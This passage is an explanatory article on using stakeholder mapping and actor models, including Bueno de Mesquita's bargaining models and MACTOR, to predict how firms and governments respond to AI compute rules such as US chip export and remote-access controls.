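# Mapping stakeholders' objectives, power and commitment to predict responses to AI compute rules

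## What analysts map, and which compute rules they map it for

Stakeholder mapping is a method for forecasting how people and organisations will respond to a policy. An analyst lists the actors who could change the policy's outcome (firms, agencies, governments, organised groups), describes each by the same few attributes, and infers what each will probably do. The idea of the stakeholder spread through management writing from the 1980s. Researchers now apply stakeholder mapping to artificial intelligence, which governments have begun to regulate through *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute suits a regulator because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while AI chips come from a supply chain in which a few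 firms dominate several key steps.

Suppose a government requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying AI chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. What will a chipmaker do? The United States adopted such a rule in November 2026, with a threshold of 12,000,000 units of an official measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

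The company could apply for licences, drop the data centres that won't say who their customers are, lobby for a higher threshold, or ask a court whether the government may regulate rented compute. Any of these could make it money, so knowing that it wants to make money hardly narrows down the prediction. The analyst also has to know what the company is able to do. A firm whose chips fill most of the world's data centres will get a meeting with the minister, while a start-up may not. Even the larger firm may decide not to fight the rule, because the affected sales are small or because it needs the same officials to approve something bigger next quarter. The analyst therefore has to assess the company's objectives, power and commitment, and a mistake about any of them can make the prediction wrong.

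The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, published a small forecast of this sort in the Federal Register (2026). In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chip exports to China and began reviewing applications case by case. It estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. That is enough for a paperwork estimate, but it doesn't cover which firms will apply, for how many chips, or what they will do if BIS turns them down.

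### Objective, power and commitment

An *objective* is what an actor is trying to achieve, such as selling more chips or staying ahead of a rival country. A *position* is the version of a particular rule that the actor would like best, which the analyst places on a scale from no rule to the strictest version under discussion. Analysts can easily mistake positions for objectives, because actors tend to announce their positions. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains public comments on BIS's chip controls and the agency's replies. One commenter cited the government's aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" and objected that the government would struggle to keep that lead by acting alone and alienating its allies. The commenter and BIS may well have shared an objective and disagreed about which rule would achieve it. An analyst who took the objection for indifference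 to the American lead would probably mispredict the commenter's next move, since the commenter might have supported a version of the rule that allied governments joined.

Actors with the same objective can also take opposite positions. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concluded that this favours Nvidia and AMD over smaller suppliers. A firm that ships a million units in the United States may send 500,000 to China, while one that ships 2,000 may send 1,000. Both want Chinese customers, but only the larger firm has much reason to defend this formula against an alternative such as a flat quota for every company.

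A single scale from "no rule" to "strictest rule" cannot represent everything stakeholders want. In 2023, some commenters asked BIS to define "operations", a word on which the whole calculation of chip speed depended and for which the industry had no consistent meaning. BIS granted the request, which has no place on the scale because it sought neither more control nor less.

*Power* is an actor's capacity to change the outcome, through law, money, supply, technology or information. It is different from willingness to use that capacity. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field, lists the levers each actor holds separately from the ways others might influence whether the actor uses them. Analysts who infer power from past victories can confuse power with willingness. A company that won its last three fights with a regulator may be strong, or it may have cared more than anyone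 else involved. An analyst who uses those wins to score the company high on both power and willingness counts the same evidence twice.

That willingness is *commitment*, which has two parts: the share of its power that an actor will use on the issue, and how long it will hold its position under pressure. An actor can be high on one and low on the other. A trade association may campaign intensely for a month and then settle, while a ministry with very few staff assigned to the issue may refuse to change its position for years.

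Game theorists also use "commitment" for a promise or move that binds an actor, so that others can rely on what it will do next. Compute rules produce many commitments of this kind. For example, an exporter that applies under the January 2026 rule has to certify that it will respect the 50% limit. The certificate binds the exporter, but it doesn't help predict how hard the exporter will lobby to raise the limit. When an analyst reports that a firm is "highly committed", it helps to know whether the analyst means a binding promise or a large lobbying effort, because a binding promise makes the firm's conduct easier to predict and a large lobbying effort may not.

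### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Management scholars will know a different trio from Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, who proposed in 1997 that managers attend to stakeholders according to their power, legitimacy and the urgency of their claims. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI supply chains, the networks of firms that pass models, data and tools to one another. It describes power as the capacity to bring about intended outcomes in interaction with others. Legitimacy is the general perception that an actor's conduct is proper under shared norms. Legitimacy often goes with legal standing, but an actor can have power without legitimacy, as criminals do. Urgency covers how time-sensitive and how critical a claim is.

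This scheme helps forecasters predict who will get a hearing, but not what they will ask for. Two chipmakers could score identically on all three attributes while one pushes to raise a threshold and the other pushes to lower it.

Urgency is different from commitment, though the two can look alike. A small data-centre operator with ninety days to obtain a licence has an extremely urgent claim but may have no resources to pursue it. A security agency can put years of effort into a control even when no deadline requires it to.

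The objective, power and commitment scheme leaves out legitimacy. Hopkins and colleagues also set it aside, because they consider AI supply chains too new to have gone through the legal and social processes that confer it. They also treat regulators as outsiders to the chain. Both choices are reasonable for studying who obtains redress when an AI system does harm. They are much less reasonable for a compute rule, because the regulator is one of the main actors and its right to act may be in dispute. An analyst using the objective, power and commitment scheme can mostly fix the omission by treating legitimacy as something that raises or lowers power, so that an agency is rated less powerful if courts doubt its authority.

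### Where power over compute comes from

Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, divides the resources of the actors around that law into legal competences, which legislation confers, and other capacities, such as expertise, money and a firm's place in the supply chain. She argues that other actors were already established in the field when the law arrived. For compute, six sources of power matter most.

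Control of chip supply is the most obvious source of power. Sastry and colleagues name chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the printing of very fine circuits onto silicon) as steps that a small number of actors dominate. Because chips are physical, whoever controls one of these steps can refuse to supply a customer, whereas an algorithm is far harder to withhold. But using this power can weaken it. Commenters told BIS in 2023 that China could probably develop more advanced chips of its own, slowly and at significant cost, and that the controls had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS conceded that its restrictions might create opportunities for Chinese firms. An analyst who scores a chipmaker's or a government's control over supply should therefore date the score.

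Hopkins and colleagues note that nearly all AI deployments depend on cloud infrastructure companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies can see who their customers are and can cut them off. They have the most power over developers who own no data centres. Several also build models and sell finished products, so a single company on the map may have the objectives of both a supplier and a competitor.

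Governments hold legal authority, but it can be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it believed it needed one. A company that dislikes the new rule could therefore argue in court that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. A map with one entry for "the United States" would miss differences between agencies. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it at all.

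Capital buys chips, factories and time. Governments have it as well as firms. The US CHIPS Act, for example, appropriated more than $52 billion for the domestic semiconductor industry. Capital can also be converted into other sources of power. One commenter complained to BIS that American venture capital and private equity were helping Chinese companies acquire talent, intellectual property and equipment from around the world.

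Talent is harder to count. Sastry and colleagues observe that every input to AI needs skilled people, and that researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with about as much data and compute as others had before them. A rule that limits compute may make such people more valuable. BIS has also restricted what "US persons" may do for advanced chipmaking in China.

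The last source is information, above all about training runs. A developer knows how large a model it plans to train next year, and its cloud provider can see the chips in use, but a government depends on what others tell it. Sastry and colleagues consider compute attractive partly because people can easily measure, report and verify it, though this is most true for those with direct access to the hardware. The dispute about "operations" shows how actors with technical knowledge can influence the rules. Commenters explained why the old measure was ambiguous, and BIS agreed and wrote a new one with its technical advisory committee.

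### What a scenario must fix

Each of these attributes can be scored only for a particular rule at a particular date. Before scoring a stakeholder such as a chipmaker, the analyst therefore writes a *scenario*, a dated account of a possible future.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has described how it built one set of scenarios. It began with 25 parameters that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It gave each a testable definition, such as the public release of a model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Each parameter could be either yes or no, giving 2^9 = 512 combinations. The team checked pairs and triplets of parameters, discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. For instance, it discarded combinations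 in which the US and China are in an escalating race but AI does not speed up AI research, because it doubted that governments would otherwise make AI such a priority. CFG admits that such judgements vary from person to person.

This procedure yields a background, but to predict responses to a rule the analyst also has to specify much more, starting with the rule's exact text. The January 2026 rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, so chipmakers gain nothing by designing new products to fit just under the limit. An analyst who missed that clause could easily predict that they would. The scenario also needs a date, because a chip that went on sale a week after publication falls outside the rule.

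A rule's enforcement can matter more than its text. For much of 2025 and 2026, US rules included BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which let a single buyer receive a fixed yearly amount of chip capacity without a licence. The exception belonged to a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had announced in May 2025 it would not enforce, and formally rescinded only in November 2026. An analyst who scored actors against the printed rules would have been predicting responses to a scheme that nobody was applying. Where a government does intend to enforce a rule, the scenario should name who checks compliance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS now expects chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres vet their customers, and to treat a data centre's refusal to provide the information as a warning sign.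 Exporters therefore do some of the inspecting, which gives them costs and information they did not have before.

The same firm, with the same objective and power, will also look quite different depending on the order of moves. BIS put the January 2026 rule into effect on the day of publication without asking for comments, so firms could only respond to a settled text. The November rule also took effect on publication, but BIS opened it to comments for 60 days, so firms have to comply and lobby at the same time. With a bill that takes two years to pass, lobbying comes first, and what a company announces in that period may be a bargaining posture.

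### FLOP and TPP

Compute rules use two units, and they measure different things. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Laws on training count the total FLOP that go into making a model, from beginning to end, so the figure describes work done, much as kilometres describe the length of a journey. *Total processing performance*, or TPP, describes how fast the machine can go. It is the unit that BIS introduced in 2023 after the argument about "operations". The formula, as the Compute Law Blog gives it, is

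TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations that a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. AMD's MI325X chip performs 1,300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 650 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 650 × 16 = 20,800. A chip that did twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers would get the same score, so a designer gains nothing on this measure by trading precision for speed. The January 2026 rule set its limit at 21,000, about one per cent above the score of the MI325X, which the rule lists as an example of a chip that may qualify.

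A limit on each chip's TPP does not restrict the number of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that American officials worried that Chinese companies could train large models by using more chips that each stayed under the original threshold of 4,800, which is probably why a lower threshold of 1,600 followed. Rules can instead add up the TPP of all the chips, as the application rules on CustomsMobile require for each exported item. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the November 2026 threshold, a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

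Converting between the units requires an assumption about how long the cluster runs. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 154 days at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, which is more realistic, it would need about 386 days. A company could thus exceed the American threshold on the day it rents the chips and stay below the European one for a year.

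The unit a rule uses also determines whose information is needed to apply it. A chipmaker can calculate the TPP of all the chips it ships before anyone uses them, while the developer tracks total FLOP as they accumulate during a training run.

### Four kinds of rule

Compute rules come in four kinds, and they give actors different things to do.

*Reporting thresholds* require an actor to tell a government something once it passes a certain amount of compute. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These rules don't require anyone to stop training, and the immediate burdens are paperwork and exposure to scrutiny. The developer's response matters most because the developer knows how much compute it has used.

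*Licence rules* forbid an activity until an official approves it, and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access is the current example. Their strictness depends largely on how the agency reviews applications. Exporters needed a licence to send an H200 chip to China both before and after January 2026, but BIS switched from presuming that it would refuse to weighing each case. An analyst who placed both versions at "licence required" on the scale of positions would have missed the change.

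*Supply controls* limit how many chips, or which chips, reach a place or a group of buyers. The 50% ceiling in the January 2026 rule is one, although it operates through a licence. A licence applicant must also certify that its exports will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. These conditions make foundries and American customers more important to map than they would be under a plain licence rule, because a foundry's production schedule becomes evidence for the certification and American customers gain an interest in how many chips their supplier sends abroad.

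*Caps* set a maximum on the compute that anyone may use for some purpose, with or without permission. These remain proposals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, for an internationally coordinated halt on frontier AI. Governments would first build the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, partly by controlling specialised chips, and would call the halt when they had the political will. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing a cap physically, by limiting the connections between chips so that no one could assemble too large a cluster.

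It is hard to place stakeholders' positions on a compute cap while its terms are undecided. Barnett and Scher list as a research question what computing resources governments would need to monitor once a halt had begun. CFG's scenarios include a binding agreement among at least twenty countries or regions that restricts models above a threshold of compute, risk or capability, "outside designated international companies or altogether". A complete ban would end a leading developer's main business, whereas a ban with exemptions might offer it a monopoly if it expects to be among the designated companies.

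## Scoring each actor and calculating the outcome

Once the scenario has fixed the rule and the date, formal actor models score each actor numerically and use a stated rule to calculate the outcome. This makes inconsistencies easier to spot than in a written analysis, where an analyst may treat a chipmaker as powerful when discussing supply chains but leave it out when discussing legislators' votes, and few readers will notice. Anyone who thinks the analyst has overrated the legislators can change their score and see whether the forecast changes.

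Stanley Feder, a political analyst in American intelligence for twenty years, valued such tests highly. He worked with models built by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes Feder's reasons for liking the models. They used country experts' observations and made it easy to avoid expecting the future to look like the past. Each forecast also depended on stated conditions, so testing it against different conditions gave the agency a list of political factors to watch.

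### Five invented actors

The simplest version needs only a table and some arithmetic. In this invented example, five actors are arguing over a compute rule. Position runs from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest rule), and power from 0 to 100. Commitment here means only the share of its power that an actor will use on the issue, and weight is power times commitment.

| Actor | Position | Power | Commitment | Weight |
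|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 10 | 70 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Developer | 40 | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Executive | 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Legislators | 85 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Campaign groups | 90 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

The executive is the most powerful actor, but it has other priorities, so its weight is lower than either company's. To get the weighted mean, the analyst multiplies each position by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight, which gives 10,610 / 226 = 46.9. To get the weighted median, the analyst adds the weights from the lenient end until they reach half the total, 113. The chipmaker brings the sum to 56 and the developer brings it to 128, so the median is the developer's position, 40.

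The mean and median differ because the median doesn't depend on how far each actor is from it. Legislators at 85 and campaign groups at 90 raise the mean, but the median would stay the same if both moved to 61, because they would still be on the strict side of 40.

The two calculations also assume different kinds of bargaining. The weighted mean is the point that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances from the actors' positions. It suits a negotiation in which everyone has to accept the result and a large defeat is much worse than a small one, so the others make concessions to whoever is furthest away. The weighted median is the position that wins a series of head-to-head contests in which each actor backs the closer of two proposals. For example, the developer's position of 40 beats a proposal of 60 by a weight of 128 to 98.

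If bargaining works like the mean, actors can gain by exaggerating their positions. A chipmaker whose true position is 10 can lower the mean to 44.5 by claiming to want no rule at all, while the median stays the same. But the median moves in jumps. Raising the executive's commitment from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the mean by two points, to 48.9, but moves the median from 40 to 60. The jump comes just above 0.8, and few analysts could tell a commitment of 0.78 from one of 0.82.

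A small change can also move the median sharply in real data. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint scores that Bueno de Mesquita used for a dispute among ten European countries over how soon emission standards should apply to medium-sized cars. Germany, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted four years, Belgium, Greece and Ireland seven, and Britain, France and Italy ten. The weighted median was seven years and the weighted mean was 7.4. Ireland supplied less than 1% of the total weight, but if it had preferred ten years, the median would have jumped to ten, while the mean would have barely changed.

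Neither calculation accounts for who has the legal authority to decide. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) distinguish bargaining models, which focus on the informal negotiation before a decision, from procedural models, which start from the formal rules about who may propose what and who moves first. In the invented example, an executive that can issue the rule alone, as BIS did in January 2026, might choose 60. The other actors' weight would then matter mainly because of the trouble they could cause afterwards.

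### Letting the actors challenge one another

Bueno de Mesquita's models start from the same three scores but also model how actors argue with each other. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes both his original model, developed from 1980 onwards, and its successor. In the original, an actor's position is the one it states or appears to hold in negotiation, which may not be what it truly wants. Capability is the influence the actor could have if everyone tried as hard as they could, and it corresponds to power. Salience is the actor's willingness to attend to the issue, and it corresponds to the share of its power that it will use.

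Each actor then considers whether to challenge each of the others to make them adopt its position. Five actors make 20 such decisions, because the developer challenging the executive counts separately from the executive challenging the developer. Scholz and colleagues, who worked at Australia's defence research organisation, pieced together the formulas from two decades of publications. The example below applies them to the invented developer and executive, leaving out an adjustment for appetite for risk.

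The developer first estimates its chance of winning, P. Each actor supports the closer of the two positions, with a force equal to its weight times the number of points by which that position is closer. No actor stands between 40 and 60, so each is 20 points closer to one position than to the other. The developer's chance is therefore its side's share of the total weight, 128 / 226 = 0.566.

Next come the stakes. A win is worth twice the distance between the two positions, as a fraction of the range that the actors occupy. The five actors span 80 points, so a win is worth 2 × 20/80 = 0.5, a defeat −0.5 and no change 0. The expected value of a challenge is

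s × [P × win + (1 − P) × defeat] + (1 − s) × win,

where s is the opponent's salience, which doubles as the probability that it will resist. The executive's salience is 0.5. For the developer this gives 0.5 × [0.566 × 0.5 − 0.434 × 0.5] + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.28.

The developer compares that with the value of waiting. The model assumes that the executive is equally likely to stay put or to drift unprompted towards the weighted median, which here is the developer's own position. It might drift because actors care about their security as well as the issue. On Scholz and colleagues' reading, an unforced drift is worth 0.25, so waiting is worth half of that, about 0.13. This is less than the value of challenging, so the developer challenges.

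For the executive, however, a challenge is worth about −0.01 by the same calculation, because its chance of winning is 0.434 and the developer will resist with probability 0.9. The developer is already at the median and has no reason to move, so the executive loses nothing by leaving it alone. The executive has the most power but ends up on the defensive because its attention is on other issues.

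After these confrontations, actors revise their positions, and the calculation starts again with the new positions. If the executive met the developer halfway, at 50, the weighted mean would fall from 46.9 to 44.7. The rounds continue until the issue is settled.

The newer model adds a fourth score, *resolve*, for how much an actor cares about reaching an agreement compared with holding firm. Despite its name, a score of 0 means the actor will accept no compromise and 100 means it will accept anything. The score measures how long an actor will hold out, a part of commitment missing from the original model. A trade association that campaigns hard and then settles would score near 100, and a ministry that never compromises would score near 0.

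Actors in the newer model can propose, counter-propose, compromise, coerce, resist or back down. No actor knows whether another is a hawk, which prefers coercion to compromise, or a dove, which prefers compromise, or whether it would retaliate or give in if coerced. Each actor starts by treating these possibilities as equally likely and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as play proceeds. An actor treats a proposal as credible if it is close enough to the actor's current position, and the actor's resolve score sets how close it must be. The actor must also treat as credible any demand it would give in to if coerced. Its new position is the average of the credible proposals it receives, weighted by the proposers' capability and salience. Play stops when another round would leave the actors worse off on average.

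The model still assumes that every actor knows everyone else's scores. A developer that conceals how much compute it plans to use breaks that assumption, and may also mislead the analyst who does the scoring. Bueno de Mesquita deals with uncertain scores by running the model repeatedly with randomly varied inputs and reporting a 95% interval around the result. This helps when the scores are imprecise, but it helps less when the experts who supply them all share a mistaken belief about what a company wants.

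### Several objectives at once

Companies that oppose each other on one question may need each other on another, which a single scale cannot show. Michel Godet, a French specialist in strategic foresight, designed a method called MACTOR to map these relationships.

The analyst begins with an influence matrix, a grid that scores how strongly each actor can affect each of the others, from 0 for no influence to 4 for a threat to the other's existence. The analyst then scores indirect influence, which passes through a third actor and is limited by the weaker of the two links. If a chipmaker's influence over a developer is 3 and the developer's influence over legislators is 2, the chipmaker's indirect influence over the legislators through the developer is 2. Adding up the direct and indirect scores shows which actors dominate the group and which depend on it.

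A second grid sets actors against objectives. Positive scores mean support, negative ones opposition, and the size, up to 4, shows how much the objective matters to the actor. These scores are invented too:

| Objective | Developer | Chipmaker | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Keep training plans confidential | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Keep advanced chips from a rival state | +2 | −3 | +4 |

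The analyst measures each pair of actors' potential as allies by averaging the strength of their feelings on every objective where they agree, and their potential for conflict by doing the same where they disagree. The developer and the chipmaker score 6 for agreement and 2.5 for conflict, the developer and the executive score 3 and 5.5, and the chipmaker and the executive score 0 and 8. The developer looks like the chipmaker's natural ally, but the executive could win the developer over by offering both a stricter chip export rule and protection for the developer's training plans. A further step weights the scores by the actors' relative power, so that a weak ally counts for less.

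This helps analysts find deals that a scale from 0 to 100 cannot show. The arithmetic is somewhat suspect, because there is no good reason to think that an influence of 4 is exactly twice an influence of 2. MACTOR also maps alliances and conflicts without predicting a rule that an analyst could later check against the real one, so its hit rate is hard to calculate.

### Deriving the response from a payoff

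All of these methods take positions or preferences as inputs. Economists more often assume what a company gains and loses, then calculate how it will behave under the rule, which Bueno de Mesquita's models do not predict.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a yearly cap on the compute that companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They leave training alone because they think a cap on it would be too harsh. Each company would receive free allowances and could sell what it did not need. Without the scheme, a company's utility is

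u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax,

where x is the number of FLOP it uses. The first term is the harm from poor model performance, which shrinks as x grows, at a rate that depends on k. The second is the cost, at a per FLOP. The company does best at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under the scheme it can also sell y FLOP of allowances at a price b, or buy them, in which case y is negative:

u(x, y) = −x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than its allowance F.

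Its best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero, because each FLOP the company uses is now one it can't sell. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1.

The size of the allowance, F, does not appear in the answer. A company with a large allowance and one with a small allowance would run the same amount of compute, and one would sell allowances to the other. The entire reduction comes from the price b, which Bornstein and Bedi assume. If a government handed out more allowances than companies wanted, the price would fall towards zero, and so would the reduction.

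The utility function covers only a single year, which is another problem if companies look further ahead. Bornstein and Bedi would hand out allowances in proportion to the FLOP each company has recently used, so using more this year would earn more allowances later. For a company exactly as efficient as the official benchmark, with no special adjustment to its allocation, those extra allowances would roughly offset the income lost by not selling allowances. The function also gives the company no option to move abroad or lobby for a bigger allowance, although Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances because they feared that companies would relocate.

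Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask who should bear a safety rule. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for some use, such as medical screening, and raises safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the generalist. Their utilities are

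generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²,

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of providing it. Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and let the companies split the revenue evenly. With no rule, the generalist provides 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25. The final level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, which is below the product's existing safety level. The generalist can now stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49. The generalist's earnings rise to 0.245, while the specialist, which pays for all the safety work, keeps about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their one-attribute model, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire in this way whenever both companies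 get a share of the revenue.

Rules on both companies can do the reverse. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than with no rule. Both would have liked to agree to this beforehand, but neither could have trusted the other to follow through. The law makes the promise binding, which game theorists call commitment. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

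The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak rule would have no voluntary safety to reduce. In this example, where customers do pay, the specialist likes the strong pair of rules best, no rule second and the weak rule least. A model cannot represent this ranking if it gives the specialist one position on a scale of strictness and assumes that the specialist dislikes proposals more the further they are from that position. Such a model would probably mispredict how the specialist responds when a legislator offers the weak rule as a compromise.

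A payoff model is only as reliable as its account of what the players want. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' political forecasts, illustrated the danger with a *Financial Times* competition in which readers had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. Perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be rational too should all choose 0, but the winning number was around 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Tetlock had misidentified the game. Readers wanted the prize, a trip on Concorde, and would have had to share their chance of it with everyone who gave the same answer, so a clever reader might have guessed a little above 0 to stand out. That explanation may be right, but he offered it after the result was known. An analyst forecasting a chipmaker's response has to identify the right game beforehand.

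### How accurate the forecasts have been

The best-known accuracy figure for Bueno de Mesquita's original model is 90%. It comes from Feder's evaluations at the CIA, which Bueno de Mesquita says covered more than 1,700 cases. The questions included how Beijing would treat Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank and whether an Italian government would fall over wage indexing. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the published assessments do not explain how accuracy was measured.

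Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who has compared game theorists' predictions with those of people role-playing the parties, noticed that the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita answered that Green had left out half of Feder's findings. Both the analysts and the model got the direction right in 90% of cases, but the model hit what Feder called the bull's eye in about 60%, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right where the two disagreed.

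Tetlock accepted that the model beat individual experts but was unimpressed. He argued that experts forecast badly and that simply averaging their opinions usually beats them too. He added that a 90% hit rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since some outcomes, such as dry weather in Phoenix, are easy to predict. The list of questions partly answers his point about difficulty. His point about averaging calls for a direct comparison between the model and averaged expert opinion, which the European Union provides.

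Robert Thomson and colleagues collected positions, power and salience for 162 issues that the EU decided, and published their tests in 2006. The original model did much worse than it had for Feder. Christopher Achen, a political scientist on the same project, found that the weighted mean of the starting positions did as well as or better than every more elaborate model the project tried. Bueno de Mesquita later ran his newer model on the same issues, plus nine others for which Thomson had resolve scores. The table gives the median and mean errors, in that order, on a 100-point scale, with all governments treated as equally powerful.

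| Issues | Newer model | Original model | Weighted mean | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | 7.7 / 8.9 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 29.4 |
| 37 with no existing policy | 8.2 / 16.9 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 |
| 111 new rather than amended | 12.9 / 23.4 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 27.9 |
| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 20.5 / 30.2 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.0 / 28.2 |

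The original model, the one behind the 90% figure, does worse than the weighted mean in every row. The newer model does clearly better than the weighted mean only on the nine issues. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every government the same middling resolve score on those nine, the newer model's mean error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost double that of the weighted mean. He takes this as evidence that resolve matters, and it may be, but nine cases are very few. Across all 162 issues, the newer model does about as well as the weighted mean. On the 99 of those issues where the two gave different answers, a statistical procedure for choosing the best predictor selected the weighted mean.

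Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is the wrong place to test his models. They are meant for disputes in which the parties can coerce one another, whereas EU governments meet constantly and trade favours across issues. The newer model does better on issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on or was legislating afresh. His defence is reasonable, and he identified those groups of issues before testing them. But all the outcomes were already known when he ran the newer model, so the tests don't meet one of his own standards, that a good forecast should be about events that have not yet happened.

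It is also unclear which side of this line compute rules fall on. A licence refusal is coercive, but chipmakers and export officials deal with each other year after year, and a company may accept one rule so that officials will be more receptive to its views on the next. Bueno de Mesquita says his models handle this kind of side deal poorly.

Other researchers have beaten the newer model on EU data. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) compared several bargaining models and found that a version of the Nash bargaining solution that accounted for salience did best. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Bueno de Mesquita reports that the salience version had a mean error of 19.5 on the 162 issues, against 22.8 for his newer model. His model looks better on median errors, which Schneider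 and colleagues did not report.

How the analyst scores power seems to matter as much as the choice of formula. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) considers the compromise model, essentially the weighted mean, the best available for EU legislation, but finds that it makes "huge prediction errors" when the analyst sets each actor's power by its formal voting weight. Bueno de Mesquita likewise got mostly better results by treating governments as equals than by using an index of voting power. In the invented example, the executive's power score of 100 would be worth rechecking if the analyst had based it on legal authority alone.

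Tetlock suggested that a mindless rule might predict as well, so Bueno de Mesquita tested the newer model against the assumption that nothing would change. Using only data from 1980, he forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. Assuming no change gave smaller errors through the 1980s, but the model did better from about 1990. He describes the model as having been ahead of events. That is a fair defence for a slow process like democratisation, but a forecast that comes true a decade late is of little use to a minister who wants to know what chipmakers will do in the ninety days after a rule takes effect.

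Outsiders have also struggled to check the method's workings, even though its main selling point is that it exposes its assumptions. Scholz and colleagues found significant errors in what had looked like the most promising published account of the original model, and say that Bueno de Mesquita has not described in the open literature how he gathers and interprets experts' answers. They cite a *New York Times* report that his former firm owns the code. He replied in that report that his papers give enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close. Scholz and colleagues reproduced his results with what they considered adequate accuracy, but raised concerns about how sensitive the model is and whether it converges on an answer. Versions of the newer model are available online, but its rules for estimating costs and updating scores are partly Bueno de Mesquita's own rules of thumb.

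A model can also predict the right outcome while being wrong about how the actors change their positions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, point out that these models are built on individual actors' shifts in position, but earlier studies had compared only the final decisions with the predictions. Someone preparing a compute rule needs to know who will shift and how. In the invented example, a final rule of 47 might result from the developer giving way to the legislators, or from the chipmaker ending its opposition and starting to move its sales abroad. A test that checked only the final number would count the model's prediction as correct in either case.

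## Asking experts for the scores

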